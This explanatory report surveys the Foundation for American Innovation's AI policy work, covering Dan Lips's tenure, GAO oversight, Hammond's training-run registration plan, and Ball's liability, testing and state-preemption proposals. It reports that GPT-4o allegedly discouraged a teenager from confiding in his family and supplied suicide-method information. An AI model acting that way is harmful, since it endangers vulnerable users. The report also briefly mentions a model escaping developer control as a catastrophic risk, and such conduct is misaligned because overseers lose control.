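# The Foundation for American Innovation's positions on AI regulation during and after Dan Lips's time as head of policy

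## What is the Foundation for American Innovation, and what was Dan Lips's role there?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology and government. Its staff publish research, advise on bills, train congressional aides and hold events for policymakers and people from the technology industry. Its four largest programs by funding are artificial intelligence, technology and telecommunications, American governance, and energy and infrastructure. Dan Lips, a former Senate staffer on homeland security, became its head of policy in 2022 and left that post between late 2024 and mid-2025. He was still a senior fellow there in 2026.

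The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and later became Lincoln Network, according to its *About* page. Executive director Zach Graves and co-founder Garrett Johnson announced the present name on April 25, 2023. In *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, Graves and Johnson (2023) explained that "Network" had suited a group that held events to introduce Washington to Silicon Valley, but that by then it also had a research team and a software team. They said the mission was the same. FAI now describes that mission as bringing innovators and policymakers much closer together, so that officials understand technology better and technologists understand government. Its politics lean right. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, described the Lincoln Network in about 2021 as an advocate of free markets,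 individual liberty and limited government.

FAI has what it calls an open voice policy. Staff may endorse positions and disagree with one another in public, and FAI "generally does not take positions as an institution." A fellow's proposal is therefore the fellow's own unless FAI has adopted it.

FAI's revenue has grown quickly, from $566,305 in 2015 to $2.5 million in 2020 and $5.1 million in 2024, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation*. *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026) gives a preliminary, unaudited figure of about $20 million for 2025. That year, foundations and nonprofits supplied 56 percent of its funding, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. It had more than 150 donors, with a median gift of $25,000 and an average of $145,000, so a small number of large gifts must account for much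 of the total.

If the 31 percent applies to the whole $20 million, industry and venture capital gave FAI about $6 million in 2025, more than its entire revenue the year before. FAI did not break that sum down by company, but it disclosed that the more than 45 sponsors of its 2025 gala included several "frontier labs," companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). This funding is relevant context for FAI's work on AI, but it is not evidence that a donor shaped any particular proposal.

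The donors FAI names include conservative funders such as the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, but also the Hewlett Foundation, Arnold Ventures and two cryptocurrency foundations, Ethereum and Filecoin. Two grants funded the kind of work Lips does. The Hewlett Foundation's grant page, *Foundation for American Innovation*, lists a March 2022 award of $300,000 over two years for research and outreach on the capacity of Congress, especially its expertise in science and technology. The Packard Foundation's entry, *The Foundation for American Innovation*, lists a 2025 grant of $1.7 million for a project on the future of the federal government.

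### Lips's career and his years as head of policy

Lips spent his first decade in policy mostly on schools. From 2000 to 2010 he worked for state and federal think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation, and then for the FBI on cybersecurity and intelligence. From 2011 to 2019 he was on the staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, according to FAI's profile *Dan Lips* (2025). There he worked on federal information security laws and led the writing of Senator Tom Coburn's last oversight report, which assessed how well the Department of Homeland Security was doing its job.

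After working at the Internet Security Alliance, a trade group, he joined FAI. Lincoln Network (2019) announced him on October 21 of that year as director of cyber and national security policy, reporting to Graves, who was then head of policy. The tax filings for 2020 and 2021 list him as vice president for national security.

Lips appears to have become head of policy in the spring of 2022. Graves still held the post on October 21, 2021, the date of his *Written Testimony of Zach Graves, Head of Policy, Lincoln Network* (2021). Lips was using the title by May 19, 2022, in *Testimony of Dan Lips to the U.S. House of Representatives, Legislative Branch* (2022). In *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023), dated April 24, 2023, Graves, by then executive director, wrote that a year earlier Lips "had just stepped up as our Head of Policy."

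The date Lips stopped being head of policy is less clear, but it fell between mid-November 2024 and late June 2025. He signed *GAO FY2025 Appropriations* (2024) as head of policy on April 26, 2024, and the House Budget Committee still gave him that title on November 15, when it republished parts of his opinion piece in *What a Trump-Musk Government Efficiency Department Should Do in Its First 100* (2024). On December 3, he signed a letter to Congress organized by Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, as a senior fellow. He may have held both positions then, since his biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, gives him both titles at once, so he could have signed as either. On June 24, 2025, he introduced himself to a House subcommittee only as a senior fellow, in *Locking in the DOGE Cuts* (2025), and FAI's profile of him from that August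 also gives only that title. The tax filing for 2024 lists him as head of policy, but it covers the whole year and so does not narrow the range.

Undated biographies do not show when Lips held the role. The *Dan Lips* page at George Mason University's National Security Institute still lists him as head of policy at "Lincoln Network," a name FAI dropped in 2023.

Nobody seems to have held the exact title of head of policy since Lips. James Wallner, a political scientist and former Senate aide, joined as a senior fellow in December 2024, according to FAI's *FAI Welcomes James Wallner and Others to the Team* (2024). He then became vice president for policy, according to the *James I. Wallner* page on his website, The Great Anchor. FAI's profile *James Wallner* (2026) listed him as a non-resident fellow as of April 8, 2026. Robert Bellafiore, a former adviser at Congress's Joint Economic Committee,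 was managing director for policy by August 2025, according to FAI's *Robert Bellafiore* (2025). Judging by titles, Bellafiore is the most likely person to be leading policy now.

Lips's Federalist Society biography says only that he "manages the policy research team" in the job. The Institute for Progress' *Zachary Graves* page similarly says that Graves managed policy and programming when he held the post. Neither biography mentions editing or approving what colleagues wrote.

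The extent of Lips's influence on his colleagues' AI work is unknown. In *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (2024), Graves credited the policy team, "bolstered by the addition of Senior Economist Samuel Hammond," with a leading role in shaping the future of AI. Lips was running that team, but Graves did not mention him. In 2024 FAI paid Hammond $255,126, more than anyone else in its tax filing, and Lips $177,042, which suggests that Hammond was not a junior analyst following instructions. But a manager can shape research without leaving a public record, by hiring people, assigning topics and commenting on drafts. The evidence therefore doesn't justify crediting Lips with Hammond's AI proposals or assuming that he disagreed with them.

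### Congress, its auditors and the writing of rules

Lips mainly studies whether Congress is equipped to oversee the rest of the government. Much of this work concerns the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO makes recommendations to agencies and lawmakers and tracks whether they follow them. Lips has argued in testimony year after year that GAO saves far more than it costs, and that Congress should fund it better and act on more of its findings.

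He has used several figures for the savings per dollar spent, and they cover different periods:

- In March 2023, in *Testimony to U.S. House of Representatives, Committee on Appropriations Subcommittee* (2023), he cited an annual average of $145 for each dollar. This was GAO's own five-year average. Dodaro (2023), in *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request*, gave it that month as head of GAO, next to a much lower $74 for fiscal year 2022 alone.
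- In September 2023, in *Legislative Branch Advancement* (2023), he set $1.31 trillion in benefits since 2002 against $11.7 billion in funding, a return of more than $100 per dollar.
- In April 2024 he cited $84 for fiscal year 2023.
- In March 2026, in *Increasing GAO's Return on Investment and Achieving Fiscal Savings* (2026), he gave $116 over the past ten years but only $79 over the past five. He repeated both numbers to the Senate in May, in *Achieving Fiscal Savings at GAO* (2026).

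The two five-year averages are the figures to compare, and the later one is a little over half the earlier one. All of these figures are based on GAO's own estimates of the benefits of its work. Lips mostly accepted those estimates in 2023, but by 2026 he wanted the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, to review GAO's method every year.

Lips has also become more critical of GAO. In 2023 he wanted Congress to grant its full budget request, and he wanted target dates for its recommendations, 5,001 of which were open. In *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* (January 2026), Lips and Soren Dayton described an agency "at a crossroads," with at least a quarter of its recommendations routinely ignored. One of their ten proposed reforms would end GAO's role in enforcing the law that limits a president's power to withhold money Congress has approved, because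 that duty pulls the auditors into partisan fights.

Lips's writing on regulation shows the same concern with capacity. In July 2023, he and Satya Thallam published an essay on the Federalist Society's blog, which FAI reposted as *Congress Should Prepare to Lead on Regulation* (2023). The Supreme Court had just ruled that President Biden lacked the authority to cancel $430 billion in student loans, and it was about to hear a case on "Chevron deference," the doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law. Lips and Thallam expected the rulings to move work from agencies to Congress, "whether Congress is ready or not." The Court overturned the doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024.

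In April 2024, Lips told senators that Congress lacked the expertise to analyze regulations, and he asked for a regulatory review team inside GAO. Congress had authorized a similar pilot in 2000, in which GAO would examine the economics of major rules, but it never funded it, and the authority lapsed in 2004. Some scholars want a separate Congressional Regulation Office. Lips has treated the GAO team as a first step that would not need a new agency.

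FAI's *Congress May Soon Have More Homework* (2024), posted a few days before the ruling, reports that House committees had 2,233 staff in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. The post also acknowledges that agencies have often made policy because somebody had to, and that for decades the expertise was mostly in the executive branch.

After the ruling, Lips signed the December 2024 Americans for Prosperity letter urging Congress to delegate less authority to agencies and to specify the limits of any authority it delegates. The signatories also backed the REINS Act, a bill that would give Congress the final say on agencies' proposed rules. FAI's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) suggests a milder change, in which committees could adopt standard wording to make clear when they are delegating a decision to an agency.

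Lips does not apply this argument to AI in any of this work, but its implications for AI can be inferred. If Congress should delegate less and write more precise laws, it should set the main AI rules itself. The statute would specify which systems it covers, what their developers must do and how far an agency may go, and Congress would have its own analysts to check the agency's rules. The argument is compatible with either strict or light rules.

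Congress amends laws slowly and AI changes fast, so a precise statute could be out of date within a year or two, and under the REINS Act an agency could not update its rules without going back to Congress. An annual reform bill, modeled on the defense authorization act that Congress passes every year, might help. Lips has suggested such a bill, although he had government waste in mind.

The argument is also limited to Congress and federal agencies. Whether Congress should override state AI laws is a question of federal preemption, which rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. In 2025, members of Congress proposed a moratorium that would bar states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period. A person could want Congress to write detailed AI rules and still want states to be free to add their own.

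### The shortage of technical staff

Congress has few people who can draft detailed AI laws. "There's a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right," Hammond, by then FAI's director of AI policy, told a reporter for Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* in 2026. Hammond described aides who arrive with no instruction except that their boss wants to do something on AI. The workload is also growing. In June 2026 two House members released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing frontier models, and legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year.

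FAI has responded partly by training people. It runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration, and co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics of technology fellowships object that too many have ties to the industry. Hammond similarly says that Nvidia's experts know chips well but that the company's views on chip sales reflect its revenue. FAI gets nearly a third of its own funding from industry and venture capital, so it is fair to ask whether those ties influence its programs too.

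The other remedy is for Congress to employ its own experts. Before the current wave of AI, FAI, then called the Lincoln Network, was already calling for the return of the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers technical advice from 1972 until Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Graves made the same case in 2018 with Kevin Kosar, now of the American Enterprise Institute, in a paper for the R Street Institute, another think tank. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Graves now thinks an equivalent would need closer to $100 million.

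GAO took over part of the old office's work in 2019, with a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing." Lips told the House in 2023 that the team had given Congress valuable advice but lacked the independence to flourish as one unit among many inside GAO. He asked Congress to authorize it separately, with more of the old office's structure. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), dated November 19, asked the leaders of both chambers to restart the old office itself.

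## What federal AI policy have FAI's staff and fellows asked for?

FAI's staff and fellows have mostly asked the federal government to monitor the few companies that build frontier models and to prepare its own agencies for AI. They have asked for little regulation of ordinary AI products. The earliest of their main proposals is also the strictest. In July 2023, Samuel Hammond proposed that companies register their largest training runs with a federal agency. Dean Ball, who became a senior fellow after working on AI at the White House, would leave most harms to the courts, although in 2026 he also proposed independent audits of AI companies.

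### Hammond's plan to register training runs

In 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas on a national AI strategy. Hammond replied on July 8 in *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023) that the right strategy depends on how soon AI will match people at nearly any mental task, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who think AGI is far off tend to worry about bias and discrimination. Hammond thought it could be near and described its risks as ranging "from existential to unprecedentedly disruptive."

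Hammond's main proposal used computing power to decide which companies to regulate. Researchers measure the computing power used to train a model by counting arithmetic operations, called FLOPs (floating-point operations). Google's PaLM, the largest model of 2022, took 2.5 × 10^24, and estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 were around 10^25. Hammond suggested a threshold of 10^26, about ten times GPT-4, which would cover the next generation of models but no existing ones. A company planning a training run above the threshold would have to register it beforehand with an agency that oversaw outside safety audits and tests. The agency could change the threshold and add criteria for smaller models that are still dangerous, such as some used in biology.

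Hammond thought this was practical because such runs cost so much that the agency would have only a handful of companies to deal with. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 more than $100 million.

Hammond also listed stronger powers the agency might need, including auditing companies' security, making them move sensitive research into secured facilities, and compelling competitors to share safety information where competition law would normally forbid it. If AGI came within reach, the leading developers might have to join a single research venture, like the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. He wanted the government to reserve its strictest rules for systems with measurable risks to human life or wellbeing, so that ordinary AI could develop freely.

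By the time Hammond testified to a House subcommittee on December 6, 2023, federal policy had moved closer to what he had asked for. President Biden's executive order of October 30 also set a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. Developers of models above the threshold had to report to the government and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. There is no evidence that Hammond's comment led to this number.

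In *White House Policy on AI*, Hammond (2023) supported these requirements, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. He admitted that using it "may be controversial" but thought the danger justified it. He liked that the order targeted only a few companies, whereas he thought the European Union's AI Act burdened the whole sector. He told the subcommittee that the threshold was about a hundred times the computing power used for GPT-4. By his own July figures it was about ten times, so the next models would come under the rule much sooner.

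Hammond had two reservations about the order. He considered computing power only a rough guide to danger, so the Commerce Department would have to keep revising the criteria. The order also required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and he asked Congress to make sure that this requirement did not expand or become cumbersome.

Most of the testimony was about the government itself. Hammond argued that even lawful uses of AI could overwhelm agencies designed for a slower pace. AI agents could file and appeal public records requests faster than officials could answer them. The Food and Drug Administration typically approves about 50 new drug molecules a year, and he doubted it could handle 500, let alone 50,000.

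His remedy was for agencies to adopt AI quickly. A single approval could clear a common AI tool for the whole government, as already happens with cloud services. The White House could survey which of nearly three million federal jobs AI might help with, and Congress could pay for training and new systems. At the Federal Trade Commission, about 30 attorneys police competition across the health care industry, partly by reading tens of thousands of emails by hand. A language model could flag suspicious ones for them to check. None of this would cost AI developers anything. In his OSTP comment, Hammond had also asked for more technical expertise in Congress, an area where his AI work overlaps with Lips's.

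### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OSTP again asked the public for ideas, this time for an AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses. It is unclear whether FAI sent one. FAI's main connection to the plan is Ball, who was the plan's primary staff drafter, according to Big Think's *Dean Ball*. He worked on it as a White House adviser before he joined FAI, so it should not count as an FAI proposal.

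On July 21, two days before the White House released the plan, Lips, who was no longer head of policy, published *Preparing American Students and Workers for the AI Workforce Transformation*, which is listed on his FAI profile. The subtitle addresses his recommendations to "the White House and Executive Branch," though he usually writes for Congress. Judging by the title, the paper is about education and training, not duties for AI companies. In 2026 Lips took related ideas to the congressional committees that control spending. He recommended that the National Science Foundation promote advanced talent in science and engineering, and that the government make its education research benefit students more.

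Hammond, by then FAI's chief economist, testified in the House again on September 17, 2025. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), he was skeptical of federal retraining programs, saying that they tend not to work well and that GAO had already counted 46 of them. He preferred on-the-job training and fewer license and credential requirements for people changing careers. Lips may well agree, since he can support preparing workers without supporting more federal courses.

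Hammond still expected dramatic advances in AI, as he had in 2023. He cited the research group METR, which had found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete tasks that take an engineer two hours and 17 minutes, so tasks that take a full working day were about two doublings away. He expected AI that can build its own successors within the decade, and leaned toward 2029.

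He had four requests for policymakers:

- The government should monitor the abilities of frontier models in real time, as a matter of national security.
- It should tighten export controls on advanced chips.
- It should fund research on how to understand and control AI models, in which he said companies were underinvesting, and improve cybersecurity.
- It should be open to very different forms of government, since earlier technologies such as the printing press had transformed political systems too.

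Hammond's 2023 comment had already included export controls and institutional reform. The main difference in his spoken testimony was what he asked of developers. He did not call for registered training runs, compulsory audits or a joint venture. He did want the government to have "early and differential access" to frontier developments, which would have to come from the companies, but he did not say whether they could refuse.

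He may have changed his mind or chosen requests that a Republican administration was likely to accept. He pointed out that the third request matched priorities in Trump's plan. A five-minute statement also leaves little room for detail, so the omission doesn't clearly show a reversal.

### Ball's case for letting courts decide

Tort law lets people sue those who injure them. Ball first wrote about it as a threat to AI companies in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a February 2025 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, before he went to the White House. Software makers had mostly avoided such suits, partly because their contracts disclaim responsibility. Ball doubted this protection would last for AI and was not sure it should.

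He considered two compromises. Companies could accept a central regulator, perhaps like the FDA, in return for limits on their liability, or they could gain legal protection by following industry best practices. He also sketched a more experimental approach, in which AI systems would negotiate a contract for each business customer that sets out who pays if something goes wrong. This approach would shield developers from tort claims, but they would probably have to publish basic information about how they train and test their models.

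By November 2025, Ball was much more positive about courts. In a Big Think essay, he argued that nobody yet knows which AI risks are real or how large they are, so it would be unwise to write too many of today's fears into statute. Common law, which judges build up case by case, deals with harms that have already happened. It can also loosen again, while he thinks agency regulation tends only to tighten.

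He uses railroads to show that courts can favor a new technology. When trains began hitting livestock, older law would have made the railroads build fences. Courts in Northern states wanted the railroads to develop quickly, so they made landowners build the fences instead. This helped the industry, but only by shifting its costs onto its neighbors.

Ball also gives the example of product liability, which expanded in the mid-20th century and contributed to the near-collapse of parts of the insurance market before the law softened again. By his own account, legislatures made some of the corrections, so the example supports courts less strongly than he suggests.

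Ball's example of an AI harm is the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot reportedly discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and gave him information about suicide methods. His parents sued OpenAI. They could do so without a law about chatbots because tort law already requires companies to take reasonable care with products that may be dangerous.

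In a negligence case like this, a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, whether the company fell short of that, and whether the failure caused the death. If the family wins, the company pays damages and its competitors learn what safeguards courts expect, but only after a death, and perhaps years later.

Congress could instead set a rule in advance, such as requiring chatbots to recognize signs of suicidal intent, refuse to discuss methods and direct the user to a crisis line. A regulator could then test products before release and fine companies that did not comply, even if nobody had been harmed. Such a rule might save lives if Congress foresaw the problem and the safeguards worked, but a poorly written one could also make chatbots cut off people who only wanted to talk.

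The obvious objection to Ball's approach is that courts act after the damage is done. Fathom, an AI policy group where Ball has also been a fellow, adds that the judges and jurors who set the standard are not experts. A juror might have to decide whether the safety testing a company did ten years earlier was reasonable at the time, in a field that had since changed completely.

Ball concedes that cases take years, that doctrine can vary from state to state, and that lawsuits do little to prevent catastrophes. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic, the damages would bankrupt the developer many times over, so the threat of even larger damages would not make it more careful. He replies that common law is suited to the near to medium term, while people are still finding out what AI does. That is a reasonable answer for financial losses or defamation, where money can repair most of the harm.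 It is less convincing for deaths, and Ball doesn't rely on it for catastrophic risks.

The Washington Examiner's *The age of AI is here* linked Ball's approach to the views of Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, who wants a national policy of not regulating AI. Ball doesn't go that far. His 2026 article in The Economist is titled "No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch."

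### Testing models or auditing companies

In spring 2026 the Trump administration considered reviewing frontier models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about AI and hacking. On May 5, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require such reviews. Ball and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, proposed voluntary testing through two existing bodies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

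The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes Ball as favoring voluntary agreements to test for catastrophic cyber and biological capabilities and opposing a mandatory "FDA for AI." In February 2025, he had listed an FDA-like regulator as one plausible compromise, with companies receiving protection from lawsuits in exchange.

In June the White House issued an order under which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. FAI presented the order as reflecting Ball's case. But Ball argued that month that the voluntary program had become an approval system in practice and that nobody knew what a company had to do to pass, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

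He wanted the government to regulate the companies and stop regulating individual models. Independent auditors certified by the government would check whether each company followed its own published safety framework. This is more demanding than voluntary testing, but a company can write an easy framework, so the proposal would need some minimum standard.

That quarter, FAI announced that Ball was joining OpenAI as head of strategic futures while remaining a non-resident senior fellow. The OpenAI job is a potential conflict of interest when he writes about how to regulate AI companies, although he had held many of these views for some time.

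Ball's audits and Hammond's 2023 plan both target the leading developers and use outside auditors. But Hammond's agency would have set industry standards and had power over each very large training run, whereas Ball's auditors would hold a company to commitments it had written itself. Hammond also wanted an agency that could force companies to cooperate on safety. Ball objected in May that the executive branch lacked the authority to compel testing, which leaves open what Congress might do.

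The gap may be narrower now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) lists Hammond's article "The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress." Later in 2026, Hammond and FAI research fellow Blaine Dillingham called a different federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, "a disaster." These titles show what he thought of each plan, but not whether he still wants compulsory registration.

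Voluntary testing could provide much of the monitoring that Hammond asked for in September 2025 if all the leading companies cooperate. By mid-2026, CAISI had testing agreements with all five leading American developers. The two men would have a real disagreement if one of those developers withdrew and Hammond still held his 2023 view.

### How far does "innovation-friendly" fit?

"Innovation-friendly" could describe a proposal that removes rules, or one that simply avoids adding them. The main proposals look like this when sorted by what they would do:

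| Proposal | Removes or limits rules? | Adds duties for developers? | Builds government capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register large training runs (Hammond, July 2023) | No | Yes | Yes, through an oversight agency |
| Speed up AI use in agencies (Hammond, December 2023) | Yes, for federal purchasing | No | Yes |
| Replace lawsuits with contracts (Ball, February 2025) | Yes, through a liability shield | Yes, basic disclosure | No |
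| Prepare students and workers (Lips, July 2025) | Unclear | Probably not | Probably |
| Monitor frontier models (Hammond, September 2025) | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Rely on common law (Ball, November 2025) | No, but discourages new ones | No, beyond reasonable care | No |
| Test models voluntarily (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) | No | No | Yes |
| Audit AI companies (Ball, June 2026) | Yes, ends review of individual models | Yes | Some |

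The label fits Ball's liability work best. It fits Hammond's 2023 plan only because he wanted to exempt everyone below the threshold. Registration and audits would have seriously burdened the companies above it, and he thought the risks justified that burden.

Several smaller proposals from 2026 would build government capacity. Research fellow Daniel King recommended more money for CAISI. Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel, and Josh Levine, who directs its technology and statecraft work, proposed a "U.S. Data Accelerator" to make more federal data available for AI development. Dillingham, King and Soham Mehta proposed technical methods for overseeing AI agents while they run, stepping in when necessary and reporting incidents. These methods could mean extra work for developers if the government required them.

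FAI's staff and fellows have also resisted new rules in federal purchasing. Ball criticized a contract clause that the General Services Administration had proposed for agencies buying AI, and Hammond and five colleagues criticized it separately. Hammond's group objected that the clause tried to solve too many problems at once, regardless of how an agency would use the AI system or how risky the system was.

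In 2026, Graves, Ball and senior fellow Josh Wentzel led an open letter asking Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and keep records, because AI could make it easier to obtain biological weapons. This was one of the firmest demands for regulation that FAI's staff and fellows made that year, and the heads of major AI companies signed the letter. The rule could prevent a catastrophe, which lawsuits probably can't, but its direct costs would fall on DNA suppliers rather than AI companies.

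## What have FAI's fellows said about overriding state AI laws?

Dean Ball has made the most detailed proposal of anyone at FAI. In October 2025 he drafted a bill that would stop states, for three years, from regulating certain aspects of how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have to publish their safety plans. FAI does not appear to have taken an institutional position on federal preemption, and the views of several of Ball's colleagues are unclear.

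### From the moratorium to the bills of late 2026

Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget package. To win votes, they renamed it a "temporary pause," cut it to five years, exempted general laws that also cover AI, and tied it to new federal broadband money, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). But Senator Marsha Blackburn turned against it, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection. The margin exaggerates the opposition, though, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear the moratorium would fail.

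In November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defense bill to override state AI laws, and President Trump backed the idea. Democrats and some Republican governors, including Florida's Ron DeSantis, objected. By early December the effort had stalled, as Reason (2025) reported.

Trump instead signed an executive order that month. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Lawfare. It also called for a federal framework that Congress could pass. The law firm Goodwin (2025) said this framework would leave some areas to the states, including child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

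An executive order can't repeal a state law, though it can start lawsuits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The claim about agencies is too broad, because they can override state law when Congress has given them the authority.

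The White House released its four-page framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticized the request as thin on details. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and formally establish CAISI, the federal AI testing center, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the draft could override three state laws aimed at frontier developers.

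Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still wanted any such law to preempt state laws. After the midterm elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that he expected members of the new Congress to favor heavier regulation and the president's veto to restrain them. Preemption is weaker in the latest bills. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, including Trahan's, that would all leave stronger state laws in place.

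### Ball's argument before he joined FAI

Ball first made a detailed case for preemption on June 17, 2024, in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, written with Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and did not join FAI until after his White House job in 2025. The paper therefore shows how his thinking developed, but not what an FAI fellow was saying in 2024.

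They were mainly responding to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It covered models that took a very large amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance," under oath, that such a model could not cause a mass-casualty attack or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure.

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could hire the experts to enforce this, or that state legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh the security tradeoffs. They also worried about a patchwork of state rules for products that companies sell everywhere. But they considered representation the most basic problem. Most of the leading AI companies are in California, so its legislature could decide how much risk the whole country should accept, even though most Americans can't vote there.

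The fellows argued that Congress should preempt mainly state rules on AI models, such as licenses and mandatory safety standards, rather than rules on how people use AI or general laws about conduct. They said states should remain free to decide, for example, whether employers may use AI in hiring. They admitted that the categories overlap and that any preemption law would probably override some rules on use as well.

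They suggested three ways to write such a law:

- Congress could block state laws that hinder the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.
- It could reserve technical standards for federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- It could limit state liability rules, so that courts would start from a presumption that the user, and not the developer, is responsible for how a model is used.

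The argument about representation holds even if SB 1047 was a good bill, but it is weaker if Congress passes nothing, because then no elected body decides how much risk is acceptable. Ball and Rozenshtein suggested that Congress might have deliberately chosen not to act on model safety. But a year later the Senate also chose, almost unanimously, not to stop the states from acting.

### What Ball's 2025 bill would do

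Ball published his draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, with the essay *Be It Enacted* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional (Ball, 2025). FAI was calling him a senior fellow on its podcast by November 24, 2025, but the bill carries only his name.

The preemption in Section 6 would bar states and cities for three years from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Within those areas, the ban would cover only obligations that regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and they would keep their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, privacy, contracts and crime.

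In return, Section 5 would require any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months to publish a safety and security framework. The framework would explain which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and when it would stop training a model or hold back its release. It would have to address catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The causes Ball lists include biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control.

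Developers would also have to publish a "model specification" if they made language models mainly for children, or if they had at least 25 million monthly users and minors might foreseeably use their products. This document describes how a model should behave, which rules users can't override, and whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. An annex would cover protections for minors, including measures against sexual content and against assisting self-harm.

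Ball used separate thresholds for the specification and the safety framework because they suit different businesses. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably had enough users to need a specification but spent too little on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence was spending heavily on research but had no public product, so it would need only the framework.

The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these duties by treating violations as unfair or deceptive practices. It could seek civil penalties and court orders, and write rules on details such as how to count users. Most companies that met a threshold when the law passed would have 180 days to publish their first documents. The preemption would expire after three years, but the duties would be permanent.

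Ball was asking for disclosure rather than a particular level of safety, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework as long as it covered every required topic. He expected courts to deal with the harms that followed, and section 4 would have judges consider how a company distributed a model and who controlled it when the harm occurred. In 2024, he and Rozenshtein had proposed restricting state liability rules. Ball describes the shift as a "change of heart" about common law.

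SB 1047's main requirement was about preventing catastrophes, which is not one of the four areas in section 6 of Ball's bill. Read literally, the bill might let California pass that requirement again, even though it was his main target in 2024.

### Colorado's law as a test

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that required many businesses to assess AI tools, such as programs that rank job applicants, for bias before using them in the state. As passed, it also required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

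Algorithmic discrimination falls within one of the four areas. But the hospital only uses the program, and section 6 protects state laws on use, so Colorado could still make the hospital assess the program for bias. The company that built the model would probably be free of its separate duty for three years, but only where that duty governed how it trained or tested the model. An applicant rejected because of her race could still sue under ordinary civil rights law.

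The answer could change if the hospital trained the model further on its own hiring records, because Ball's definitions would make the hospital a developer of the adapted model. It could then argue that Colorado was regulating a developer's "evaluation" of a model, and that the state's assessment requirement no longer applied. Congress would need to fix this to preserve the distinction between building AI and using it.

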